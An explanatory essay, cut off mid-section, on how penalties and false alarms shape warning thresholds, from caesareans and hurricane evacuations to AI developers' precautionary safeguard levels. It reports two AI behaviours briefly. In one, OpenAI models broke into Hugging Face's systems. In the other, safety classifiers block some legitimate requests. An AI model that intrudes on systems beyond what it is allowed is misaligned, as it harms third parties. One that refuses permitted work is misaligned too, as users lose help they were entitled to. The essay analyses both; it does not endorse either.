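A doctor may be sued for missing a diagnosis because she didn't order a blood test, but rarely for ordering an unnecessary one. A caesarean is different because it can seriously injure the patient. An obstetrician can be sued for operating too late or for an injury the operation caused. Liability therefore raises the penalties for both waiting and operating, and its overall effect depends on which rises more.

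Suppose an obstetrician, like the earlier forecaster, loses 49 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, so her threshold for operating is 2%. If she instead loses an average of 10 for each unnecessary operation, because some patients are injured and sue, her threshold rises to about 17%, even though the penalty for a miss hasn't changed. If the right threshold is 10%, she has gone from operating too readily to operating too seldom.

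This doesn't explain why doctors who are free of both penalties would choose more caesareans. Fees are unlikely to be the main reason, since military doctors are more likely than others to be on salary. Convenience may be a reason, because a caesarean is quicker and more predictable than a long labour. Some obstetricians may also believe surgery is safer for the baby, and act on that belief more freely when nobody can sue over the mother's injuries.

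Other research has found that lawsuits encourage caesareans. *Behavioural factors associated with fear of litigation*, a review of caesarean research, cites an American study in which 17.2% of clinicians who had been sued recommended the operation, compared with 11.3% of those who hadn't. Another study found that lawsuits had only a modest effect on the obstetricians who were sued and on their hospital colleagues.

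These results don't necessarily contradict the military study. An obstetrician sued over a delayed caesarean may become more afraid of delay, while immunity removes the fear of suits over both delay and surgical injuries. The clinicians who had been sued may also have handled riskier births, or been quicker to operate even before they were sued.

### Fear, fees and concern for the patient

An extra test can protect the doctor from a lawsuit, earn her a fee and help the patient. A pathologist whose practice bills for each additional test of a tissue sample may sincerely say that she orders them because she fears lawsuits, but she might still order fewer if she were on a salary.

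The military comparison partly separates the effect of fear from the effect of fees. Any difference in how military and civilian hospitals pay doctors should affect the care of both family members and service members, so the comparison subtracts its effect. But the result may not apply to doctors whom insurers pay for each test. Fear might affect them more, because a test that reassures them also earns them money. Or they may already order so many tests for the fees that fear leads to few additional ones.

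Concern for patients is harder to separate from fear, because a missed melanoma is a disaster for the patient as well as a legal risk for the doctor. Reisch and colleagues asked their 160 pathologists about both motives. More of them cited patient safety than malpractice for nearly every step:

| Step | Because of malpractice concerns | Because of patient safety |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering extra laboratory tests | 71% | 90% |
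| Recommending another tissue sample | 78% | 91% |
| Asking for more slides | 81% | 95% |
| Getting a second review | 78% | 91% |
| Adding caveats to the report | 85% | 89% |

Doctors would probably rather give patient safety as their reason, so the gap between the columns may be exaggerated. But the overlap between the two reasons makes the 95.2% figure a poor measure of waste. A pathologist who asks for a second opinion out of both fear and concern for the patient would still ask for one without the fear. The military figures suggest this is usual, at least for hospital testing, because doctors whose patients couldn't sue still ordered nearly four-fifths as many tests.

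## What do false alarms cost the people who act on them?

An unnecessary blood test wastes some money and leaves a sore arm, so C, the cost of acting in the cost-loss rule, is small. But some protective actions kill people, so a threshold for acting that is too low can cause deaths, as can one that is too high.

### The road out of Houston

In September 2005, three weeks after Hurricane Katrina killed more than 1,200 people, Hurricane Rita crossed the Gulf of Mexico towards Texas with winds that peaked at 175 mph. An estimated 2.5 million to 3.7 million people fled. Drives that normally took a few hours took 18 to 24, in great heat, and cars ran out of fuel and blocked the lanes. A bus fire killed 23 people. Rita then weakened, turned slightly and came ashore near the Louisiana border, and Houston had only fallen trees and power cuts.

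Hurricane Rita's own force killed seven people across all the states it hit, and at least 55 more deaths in Texas were indirect, according to *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Rita* (Knabb, Brown and Rhome, 2006). Later totals are higher. Texas linked 139 deaths to Rita, 73 of them before the storm reached the state, according to *Will Another Traffic Nightmare Precede the Next Big Storm?* (The Texas Tribune, 2015). *Reflection on Lessons Learned* (Baker, 2017) attributes more than 100 of at least 119 deaths to the evacuation. That count is higher than 73 presumably because it includes people who died after landfall, for instance on the way home.

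The counts differ because someone has to judge whether a sick 85-year-old who died in a traffic jam would have died that week anyway. Firehouse's *Number of Deaths Related to Rita Difficult to Determine* reports that Harris County, which contains Houston, attributed 33 deaths to the storm, although its medical examiner's office said nobody there had died in the storm itself. One of the 33 was a woman found dead on a sidewalk three days before landfall. The National Weather Service attributes 49 deaths around Houston to the evacuation, but its county figures add up to 49 only if they include three people who died of carbon monoxide poisoning in homes without power. Even the lowest of these counts is several times the number of people killed by wind and water.

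This doesn't mean that forecasters overrated Rita. It came ashore about 70 miles from Galveston, and two-day forecasts over the previous decade had been off by about 160 miles on average, so nobody could have ruled out a direct hit two days ahead. If a direct hit would have killed 1,200 people, and evacuating would have saved them all, an evacuation that kills 100 saves lives on average whenever the chance of a direct hit is above about 8%.

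Millions of households decided for themselves whether to evacuate, but that sum treats the evacuation as a single decision. Many lived inland, where the storm surge could not reach them, and left because they had just seen pictures of New Orleans. The order for the coast took effect at 6 p.m. that Wednesday, and coastal residents who waited for it found the roads already full, according to the National Weather Service. C isn't fixed in an evacuation, because each family that left unnecessarily made leaving slower and more dangerous for those who needed to go.

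The death counts don't show how many people a smaller evacuation would have saved, because they don't count evacuees from the surge zone separately. When Hurricane Ike threatened the same coast in 2008, about 1.5 million people left, their trips took six to eight hours on average, and only seven of the 74 deaths in one assessment came before landfall. But Texas had also become better at opening inbound lanes to outbound traffic, so the smaller number of evacuees doesn't fully explain these results.

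### Fukushima and the nursing homes

The evacuation around the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011 was not a response to a false alarm, since the damaged reactors did release radiation. It matters here because it shows how deadly a protective action can be over months and years. The government told everyone within 20 km to leave on 12 March, the day after the earthquake. On 22 April it gave people further out a month to go if they faced an extra dose of 20 millisieverts a year or more. More than 1,700 people in the prefecture eventually died of causes indirectly related to the earthquake, mainly the stresses of life as an evacuee, according to *Was the Risk from Nursing-Home Evacuation after the Fukushima Accident Higher than the Radiation Risk?*

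Old people were especially vulnerable. *Public health after a nuclear disaster* describes a study that followed 1,215 elderly residents of care facilities until 2013. Those who moved out at the time of the disaster were 3.37 times as likely to die as those who did not, though the estimate is uncertain (1.66 to 6.81 times). Residents weren't randomly assigned to stay or leave, so part of the gap may reflect which homes had to leave.

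Critics of the evacuation's size have a good case about the April order. Its limit of 20 millisieverts is the bottom of the 20-to-100 range that the International Commission on Radiological Protection recommends for emergencies. Radiation experts usually assume that a dose of 1,000 millisieverts adds about five percentage points to a person's lifetime risk of fatal cancer, so 20 would add about a tenth of a point. The cancer would also take years to appear, so a woman of 85 has very little to gain from avoiding that dose, and she may not survive the move.

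The March evacuation order is harder to fault, because nobody yet knew how much radiation the reactors would release. A smaller evacuation would not have saved all 1,700 people, since the count covers deaths related to the earthquake in general and can include people who had lost their homes to the tsunami. Staying can also be dangerous, because a nursing home in an emptied town may soon run short of staff and medicine. The people most likely to have been saved were frail residents whom officials could have left in place for a time, with supplies, while everyone else moved.

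US nursing-home residents who evacuated before Hurricanes Katrina, Rita, Gustav and Ike were also more likely to die than those who sheltered in place, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations Among Florida Nursing Home Residents After Hurricane Irma*. But 12 residents of one Florida nursing home died after Irma in 2017, when the building lost its air conditioning. A single evacuation order applies the same threshold to everyone, although leaving is much riskier for some people than for others.

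### Do people stop listening?

Tens of thousands of people refused to leave for Hurricane Ike, and The Texas Tribune reports that many of them were thinking of Hurricane Rita. One was Eric Pallares of Houston, who had spent 25 hours driving to Dallas with his newborn son in 2005 and came home to some downed trees. He stayed for Ike, took a foot of water in his house, and said he would probably do the same again. Two decades after Rita, officials around Galveston still worry about how to warn people of a storm without causing panic, according to Public Health Watch (2026).

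Pallares had learned that leaving is miserable, but he doesn't seem to have concluded that forecasters exaggerate, so this may not be a case of the boy who cried wolf. His estimate of C had gone up, which raised his threshold for leaving. If people usually stay for this reason, wider roads and better traffic plans will increase compliance more than issuing fewer warnings will.

Tornado warnings are a better test of whether false alarms make people distrust warnings, because sheltering usually takes minutes and people learn little from a false alarm about how much trouble sheltering is. Roughly three in four US tornado warnings are false alarms, so people have had many chances to stop trusting them.

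Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from 1986 onwards with the false alarm ratios of different parts of the country. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher, even after they allowed for the strength of the tornado and the length of the warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, summarise the result as 29% to 40% more casualties in places with high ratios, but they don't define "high".

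Casualties are the outcome that matters most, and counting them doesn't depend on people's memories. But they are indirect evidence of lost trust in warnings, because the data don't show whether the victims heard a warning and ignored it. In a region where tornadoes tend to come at night, for example, the darkness might lead to both more false alarms and more deaths, even if residents still trusted the warnings.

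Trainor and colleagues telephoned households in 17 US counties between 2008 and 2010, within about a month of a tornado or a warning there, and completed 804 interviews about what people had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken any protective action. The researchers estimated that the odds of acting were about 18% lower for every ten points added to the ratio. If 80% of people act in one county, about 77% would act in another where the ratio is ten points higher. The odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing fell more, by about 39%.

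It is unclear how this could happen, because people had almost no idea what their county's ratio was. About 65% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale of frequency, though most areas had a ratio above 50%. The ratio people perceived did not predict what they did, nor was it predicted by the actual ratio once other factors were taken into account. People also disagreed about what a false alarm was. For 41% it was a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen, for 35% an unjustified warning, and for 7% a siren test or malfunction.

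Perhaps people absorb their local record without being able to put it into numbers. But one or two unusual counties could also produce much of the effect, because the survey covered only 17 counties and the ratio could therefore take only 17 values. Only 11% of the sample responded, and Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

But a larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found that the actual local false alarm ratio did not predict whether people reported taking action after a tornado alert. The study used four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern US in the summer of 2016. On average, participants estimated the ratio at 39%, when the real figure was about 88%.

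The study was fairly precise, so its null result probably doesn't just reflect a small sample. For a ten-point increase in the real ratio, the 95% range for the change in the odds of acting runs from a 3% fall to a 15% rise in two of the surveys, and from a 6% fall to a 13% rise in the other two. The 18% fall in the earlier study lies well outside both ranges, so chance probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

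Several differences between the studies could explain it:

- Lim and colleagues' counties were bunched near the top, and about 30% of participants lived where every warning had been false. That says a lot about whether 100% is worse than 85%, and little about whether 75% is worse than 50%.
- Their participants recalled a past tornado, which may have been years earlier. Faulty memories would tend to hide an effect.
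- The south-east has many brief, weak tornadoes, and its residents may have different habits from people in Oklahoma or Kansas.

In surveys by Lim and colleagues, people who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to have acted on a tornado warning, which the researchers call counterintuitive. Each extra point on the perceived false alarm ratio went with about 1% higher odds of acting. Acting on warnings may make false alarms seem more common, because people who take shelter remember that no tornado came, while those who sleep through the siren have no false alarm to remember. The result may also not be general, since a survey of Nebraska undergraduates that Lim and colleagues cite found the opposite.

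The evidence on how people intend to respond is also mixed. A 2015 study by Ripberger and colleagues found that false alarms and missed tornadoes each lowered trust in the Weather Service, and that people with less trust were less inclined to respond to a future warning. In Lim and colleagues' surveys, 44% said a false alarm would make them more critical of later warnings, but 58% said it would make them more likely to listen and follow directions. Relief and gratitude rose more than other emotions when a warning proved false. Stated intentions about a hypothetical storm are the weakest of these measures, particularly when the same people say they will be both more sceptical and more obedient.

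In a 2015 experiment, LeClerc and Joslyn varied the number of false alarms in winter weather warnings while holding everything else constant. Lim and colleagues describe the effect of adding false alarms as only moderate, and reducing them did not significantly improve compliance. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms reduce compliance in some circumstances, but by much less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf implies. For years, American tornado warnings have been false more often than the boy's alarms were, yet most people still report paying attention to them.

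### When every hazard is on the label

A warning that never proves false can also lose its force if it appears among too many others. Drug labels are the best-documented case. According to Psychiatric News' *Drug Labels Suffering From Information Overload*, Jon Duke and colleagues used software to extract the side effects from all 5,602 labels that were on a US government website on 17 December 2009. The labels listed an average of about 70 different side effects, with a median of 49. Eighty-four labels listed more than 300, and one listed 525.

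The lists of adverse events on drug labels have been growing. The median number of events was 43 for drugs approved in the 1960s and 63 for those approved in the most recent decade, according to the UCSF School of Pharmacy. In 2006 the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates the labels, introduced a new format partly to discourage exhaustive lists of minor and infrequent events, but labels in that format listed more events than the others.

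A drug company's incentives resemble those of the forecaster who pays nothing for sandbags. Adding a side effect to a label costs it almost nothing, while a patient who suffers an unlisted one may sue. But some of the growth in these lists must reflect real knowledge. As Better Health's *CYA TMI?* points out, newer drugs go through stricter trials and closer monitoring, and widely used drugs generate more reports. The 200 most commonly dispensed drugs had a median of 79 listed adverse events, against 47 for the rest.

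Duke's count therefore doesn't show how much of the list is over-rating. That would require checking each entry against the evidence. Christine Cheng and Joseph Guglielmo, two pharmacists who commented on the study, drew a test from the regulator's own guidance, under which a label should generally leave out events that were no more common with the drug than with a placebo and include only those the drug could plausibly have caused. An entry that fails this test is a hazard rated too high, though even an entry that passes can do harm by taking up space.

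Suppose a doctor has time to take in only 20 entries on a drug label and, because nothing marks the important ones, chooses them at random. If the label has 20 entries, five of them serious, she learns all five. If the company adds 50 trivial ones, she learns one or two of the five on average. Real doctors don't read at random, and neither Duke nor the pharmacists measured how many serious warnings doctors overlook, so the size of the harm is unknown.

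The usual remedy is a higher tier of warning. American drug labels have one, a box at the top for the gravest risks. *Study of serious adverse drug reactions using FDA-approved drug labeling and MedDRA* found such a box on 367 of 1,164 labels, or 31.5%. Many of those drugs may deserve it, but a doctor who sees the strongest warning on nearly every third drug learns less from it than she would if it were rare. Warnings are also slow to disappear. *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings* cites the boxes on hormone replacement therapies as an example of labels that may still carry outdated information while they are being updated.

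### How much should trust raise the threshold?

Suppose a false alarm makes some people ignore later warnings, and call the resulting harm D. A warning then saves pL on average and costs C, as before, but with probability 1 − p it also costs D. It is worthwhile when pL − C is greater than (1 − p)D, which gives

p > (C + D)/(L + D).

When D is zero, the threshold is C/L, as before, and it rises as D grows. The formula has the same form as the one for the forecaster's private threshold, with D, the damage to trust, in place of f, her penalty for a false alarm. So some penalty for false alarms can be useful, because it makes her take account of a harm she would otherwise leave to the next forecaster.

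Suppose the town receives 20 more warnings, each with a 30% chance of a flood. If heeding a warning costs C = 1 and prevents a loss of L = 10 when a flood comes, heeding each one is worth 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2 on average.

| Share of people who ignore the next 20 warnings after one false alarm | D | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% |
| 1% | 0.4 | 13% |
| 5% | 2 | 25% |

Ripberger and colleagues found that misses damage trust too, which lowers the threshold. If a miss does harm M to later compliance, the threshold becomes (C + D)/(L + D + M). With these values of C and L, concern for trust still raises the threshold if a miss does less than nine times as much damage to trust as a false alarm, and lowers it if a miss does more.

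The tornado surveys allow a rough estimate of the effect. In the earlier invented set of 1,000 storms, raising the threshold cut the false alarm ratio from 76% to 67%, but forecasters warned of only 50 tornadoes instead of 70. If 80% of people heed the warnings at the lower threshold, and we accept Trainor and colleagues' estimate in full, compliance rises to about 83% at the higher threshold. But 83% of people heeding warnings of 50 tornadoes is equivalent to everyone heeding warnings of 41, compared with 56 at the lower threshold.

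The higher threshold also spares people many unnecessary trips to the basement, so the better choice still depends on what sheltering costs. If false alarms had no effect on trust, the lower threshold would be better whenever sheltering costs less than about 14.2% of the losses it prevents. That figure falls to 13.5% with the estimated effect on trust, and only to about 12.5% with the larger effect on sheltering. Lim and colleagues, who found no loss of trust in their surveys, advise forecasters who are unsure whether to issue a warning to issue it. On these numbers, that is good advice where sheltering costs less than an eighth of the losses it prevents, even if false alarms do reduce trust.

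## Why have AI developers applied stronger safeguards before they knew they were needed?

AI developers have followed a rule much like Lim and colleagues' advice to warn when in doubt. They started in 2025, when Anthropic could no longer show that its newest model was too weak to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Unlike forecasters, developers have to pay for much of the protection themselves.

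On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it had never before applied to a released model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined whether the model needed them and was still trying to find out. This was a precautionary activation, in which a developer applies a higher level of safeguards before establishing that the model needs them.

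### What the tests of Claude Opus 4 found

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, called for ASL-3 safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training (roughly an undergraduate degree in science or engineering) to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic did most of its own testing on biological weapons, because a pandemic would have the largest consequences.

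Anthropic decided to use ASL-3 before it had finished testing Opus 4. Its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold to need only the ordinary safeguards, ASL-2. But that model had improved on some of the biology tests, and Anthropic expected its successors to come close to the threshold soon, so it planned to put ASL-3 on its next most advanced model even if it hadn't established a need. It gave two reasons, which apply whether or not Opus 4 itself was dangerous: it wanted the safeguards ready before a model required them, and it expected to have to refine them and wanted to start early.

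In the most direct test, people in groups of 8 to 10 each had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Every plan contained critical failures, but graders gave the internet group an average of 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 42%, and the group with Opus 4, a larger model released on the same day, 63%.

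Anthropic set two thresholds for this trial in the system card, which reports a model's safety tests. The risk was acceptable if a model multiplied people's scores by 2.8 or less, and there was significant additional risk if it multiplied them by 5 or more. Opus 4 multiplied them by 2.53, which is below the lower threshold, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3.

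That was a reasonable reading of a small trial. Anthropic reports a spread of 13 points for both the internet group and the Opus 4 group. If those are standard deviations, Opus 4's ratio is uncertain by about 0.5 in either direction, so the true figure could easily be above 2.8. Sonnet 4's ratio of 1.70 was much further from that threshold.

The upper line, set at five times the internet group's score, was less useful. In discussing the system card, *Claude 4 You Safety and Alignment* points out that five times the group's 25% is 125%. Even perfect plans would have scored only 4 times as high as the group, so this measure could clear a model or leave it in doubt, but could not show that it was dangerous.

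The other tests gave conflicting results. On two long virology tasks, a score below 50% counted towards ruling a model out and a score above 80% towards ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the older model and far below Anthropic's threshold of 27. Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte found that it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon but still made errors that would have stopped many people.

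Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64% on the virology tasks, so those results didn't rule out that it had reached the threshold either. Anthropic still judged it to be below the threshold, mainly because it had improved much less than Opus 4 and the Deloitte specialists found it similar to the older model, and released it under ASL-2. The company weighed all the evidence together rather than applying a fixed score, and its doubts about one model did not lead it to apply the higher safety level to every new model.

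Anthropic reserved the right to return Opus 4 to the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards if further testing showed that they were enough. It set no date for deciding, whereas Japan's tsunami forecasters expect to replace their worst-case assumption within minutes.

### Moving the burden of proof

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic relied on tests it specified in advance. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that the company changed this in October 2024 by requiring itself to make "an affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold. Anthropic explained that predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious about the real threshold. If it couldn't make the case for a model, the model got the stronger safeguards.

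Suppose, for example, that a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its new model has crossed a threshold. It runs a test that 95% of models above the threshold and 50% of those below it would pass. The chance drops to about 2% if the model fails and rises to 32% if it passes.

A policy that requires proof of danger, meaning a chance above 50% that the model is over the threshold, would give this model the lower level of safeguards whether or not it passed the test. A policy that requires proof of safety, meaning a chance below 5%, would give it the higher level if it passed. But a model that passes is still about twice as likely to be below the threshold as above it, so many of the models given the higher level won't need it.

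Suppose AI then improves until 90% of the models below the threshold also pass. Passing now raises the chance that a model is above the threshold only from 20% to 21%, and failing lowers it only to 11%. The developer can no longer prove safety with this test, so it applies the higher level of safeguards to every new model, while a policy that required proof of danger would never assign that level. A "cannot rule out" standard therefore makes the developer apply stronger safeguards when it is uncertain, which gives it a reason to develop better tests.

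By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests the company could run quickly. This wasn't strong evidence of high risk, but it meant Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. The company had supported a large laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

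A high rating based on this test doesn't overstate the danger as long as the developer reports it as "we could not rule this out", as Anthropic did. By the cost-loss rule, a 5% standard is sound if the safeguards cost less than a twentieth of the loss they would prevent with a model that really had crossed the capability threshold. The estimate of that loss has to account for how rarely anyone would attempt an attack.

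In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's estimate that even a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. On that estimate, safeguards that lowered the yearly chance by a hundredth of a percentage point would be worth billions of dollars a year, but it is hard to know how much safeguards lower it.

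### What ASL-3 costs

ASL-3 has two parts. One makes it harder to steal the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, because a thief could run the model without safeguards. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. For example, an employee who needs access to the weights must give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

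The policy's estimate for security work was 5% to 10% of employees, and 5.2% worked in security or related roles at the time of the activation. The extra cost was smaller than that figure suggests, because some of those people would have worked there anyway and many of the controls are standard at other security-conscious companies.

The other part makes it harder to misuse the model. Separate AI models called classifiers monitor what users ask and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of harmful material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Running them takes what Anthropic described as a "moderate" amount of additional computing power.

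Classifiers also block some legitimate requests. Anthropic called such mistakes inevitable but expected them to affect only a narrow range of traffic, and it offered exemptions to organisations it had vetted. Whether or not the model has crossed the threshold, a scientist who can't get an answer about a vaccine bears part of the burden of ASL-3, just as a family stuck in traffic bears part of the burden of an evacuation.

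Nine months later Anthropic wrote that it had implemented ASL-3 on its own and at "reasonable costs". It was much less confident about higher levels. It cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

### OpenAI follows in July

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of Anthropic's first policy. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before the company can deploy a model with "High capability" in a dangerous field. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give a novice meaningful help in causing severe harm.

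On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice in this way, but it treated the launch as High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution. Anthropic made the same kind of decision but described it differently, applying the safeguards while leaving open whether its model had reached the threshold.

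OpenAI had reasons to think its test results could understate or overstate ChatGPT agent's abilities. It considered the results a lower limit on what the model could do, because better prompting or more training might bring out abilities its testers had missed. But the model could also look up answers online, which would raise its score on a reasoning test without showing that it could reason through the problem.

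### One rating confirmed, others left open

The clearest test of a precautionary rating came a year later, in cybersecurity. A model reaches Critical, the level above High in OpenAI's framework, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model called Astra. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on preliminary results. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It cited its 2025 biology precautions as a precedent.

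Twenty-five days later OpenAI confirmed the rating. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so the company built a new test from 20 recent ones. While taking it, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model on 3 September as GPT-6 Astra, its first at the Critical level.

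OpenAI could settle the question quickly by letting the model attack real software on its own computers and seeing whether it got in. Nobody can run the equivalent experiment with a biological weapon, so biologists have to judge the danger from written plans and harmless laboratory tasks. Precautionary ratings in biology will therefore probably remain unproven for much longer, whether or not they are right.

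The Astra rating was also more burdensome than ASL-3 had been. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, although some of the delay followed an incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company warned that its safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including cyberdefense and some tasks with no obvious link to security. It expected more of this disruption at launch than it ultimately wanted.

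Anthropic has kept the biology safeguards it adopted as a precaution, though it has not proved that they were necessary. In the July 2026 version of its policy, the company promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. In October it reported testing three generations of its biological classifiers with an automated system that searched for ways around them.

Anthropic has loosened the biology safeguards on one public model, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). It has strengthened those on its latest models, according to an Associated Press story carried by WDBO, a Florida radio station.

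Anthropic's language has remained cautious too. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat the model as having" the ability to help people make known chemical and biological weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, notes that the company already treats several Claude models this way. Anthropic first took this step provisionally for one model, and now does so routinely for its strongest ones.

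Anthropic took a different kind of precaution over AI that can do AI research. If a model crossed a set threshold for this ability, company policy required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the danger of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before replacing that policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, as it had promised to do for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

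### A test based on arguments

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, describes the argument a developer should be able to make once its models reach a given capability. This replaces a series of future safety levels, each with its own list of controls. For known biological weapons, for instance, the developer should be able to argue strongly that using or stealing the model won't make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic presents these arguments as recommendations for the whole industry and doesn't promise to follow them if its competitors don't. It lists separately what it plans to do on its own.

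The new test still puts the burden of proof on the developer, but somebody has to decide whether the argument is good enough. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined one of the first such arguments, in which Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported that conclusion.

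The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the burden of proof. Anthropic's policy has a second threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which covers new weapons rather than known ones. According to The Next Web, a model used to cross this threshold if it could "significantly help" the people or states that might develop such weapons. In May 2026 Anthropic changed the wording, and a model must now be able to "functionally substitute" for the rare experts that a weapons project would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the danger it was worried about.

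A few weeks later, in the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the new threshold. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could give well-resourced groups significant help, which sounds very close to the old wording. The 2024 test required a model to be sufficiently far from the threshold, so this much doubt would probably have triggered the higher level. Doubt had led Anthropic to apply the stronger safeguards to Opus 4.

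The difference may be smaller in practice than in wording. If a model crosses the second threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and to advise governments on early detection. Zvi accuses the company of moving the goalposts, but he also calls the classifiers it imposed on biology "draconian". Outside reviewers of the later Mythos 5.1 agreed that it probably didn't cross the new threshold, though they thought more powerful models would need deeper testing.

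### The promises Anthropic changed

Critics had accused Anthropic of weakening its commitments on the day it activated ASL-3. In September 2023 the company had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that it had released an ASL-3 model without doing so. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that a 2024 revision had changed what the levels meant, and that every change went through a defined process ending with its board. It later added that the current policy set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered detailed tests to warn that a model was approaching those thresholds.

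Anthropic had recorded the change seven weeks earlier, in its changelog for 31 March 2025. It said it had decided not to keep the commitment because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels, and that it would instead reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. "Quietly" is still a fair description, since the main version history on its website mentioned the new commitment but not that it replaced an old one. In the system card for Opus 4, Anthropic reported that it had still tested the model for the next level, ASL-4. The model did about as well as its predecessor on the automated tests.

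On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic also narrowed the list of thieves the standard required it to guard against. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders, including any employee who has, or can request, access to systems that process the model's weights.

Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people misusing the model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the classifiers than through theft. It also argued that so few employees could steal the weights that they added little to the risk. The second argument is weaker, because one employee is enough to steal the weights, and Anthropic warned in its report on the activation that stolen weights would let an attacker escape all its monitoring. However, the rule requiring a second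 person's approval still applied to these employees, so the company kept a safeguard against such theft.

Easing the obligations attached to a rating makes the rating less informative. In the earlier flood example, a high rating from a forecaster who bore 4 units of the obligations implied a chance above 10%, but one from a forecaster who bore none implied only a chance above 2%. Similarly, if a company can ease a level's obligations just before assigning it, the level is weaker evidence of how dangerous the company thinks the model is. Weaker safeguards also prevent less harm if the danger turns out to be real.

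In May 2025 the effect was probably modest, since Anthropic kept most of ASL-3 and published both changes. The February 2026 rewrite went further. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the original idea, defends the new policy in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He explains that such policies were meant to force companies to work urgently on safeguards. That only works if the company expects to be bound by the policy. A critic commenting on the post recalled Anthropic employees insisting that the policy was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Zvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

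Williams and Freund view the change more favourably. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but they worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

A company can also fail to meet its obligations without changing them. According to The Next Web, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biological classifiers had not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors use these platforms to help train and test its models. About 50,000 people had used them for roughly 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging.

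Anthropic used another Claude model to search the transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from people it had asked to look for weaknesses. Employees read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considered it very unlikely that the gap had raised the real-world risk, but it concluded that other unknown gaps were more likely than it had thought. For most of ASL-3's first year in force, one of its main safeguards was missing for tens of thousands of people.

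## Have precautionary AI ratings proved too high, and who would gain if they were?

The lack of clearly concerning misuse while the classifiers were off is only weak evidence that the ASL-3 rating was too high, because very few contractors who test chatbots want to build a weapon. A better test is to put beginners in a laboratory, give half of them AI models, and compare how far the two groups get.

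### Beginners in a laboratory
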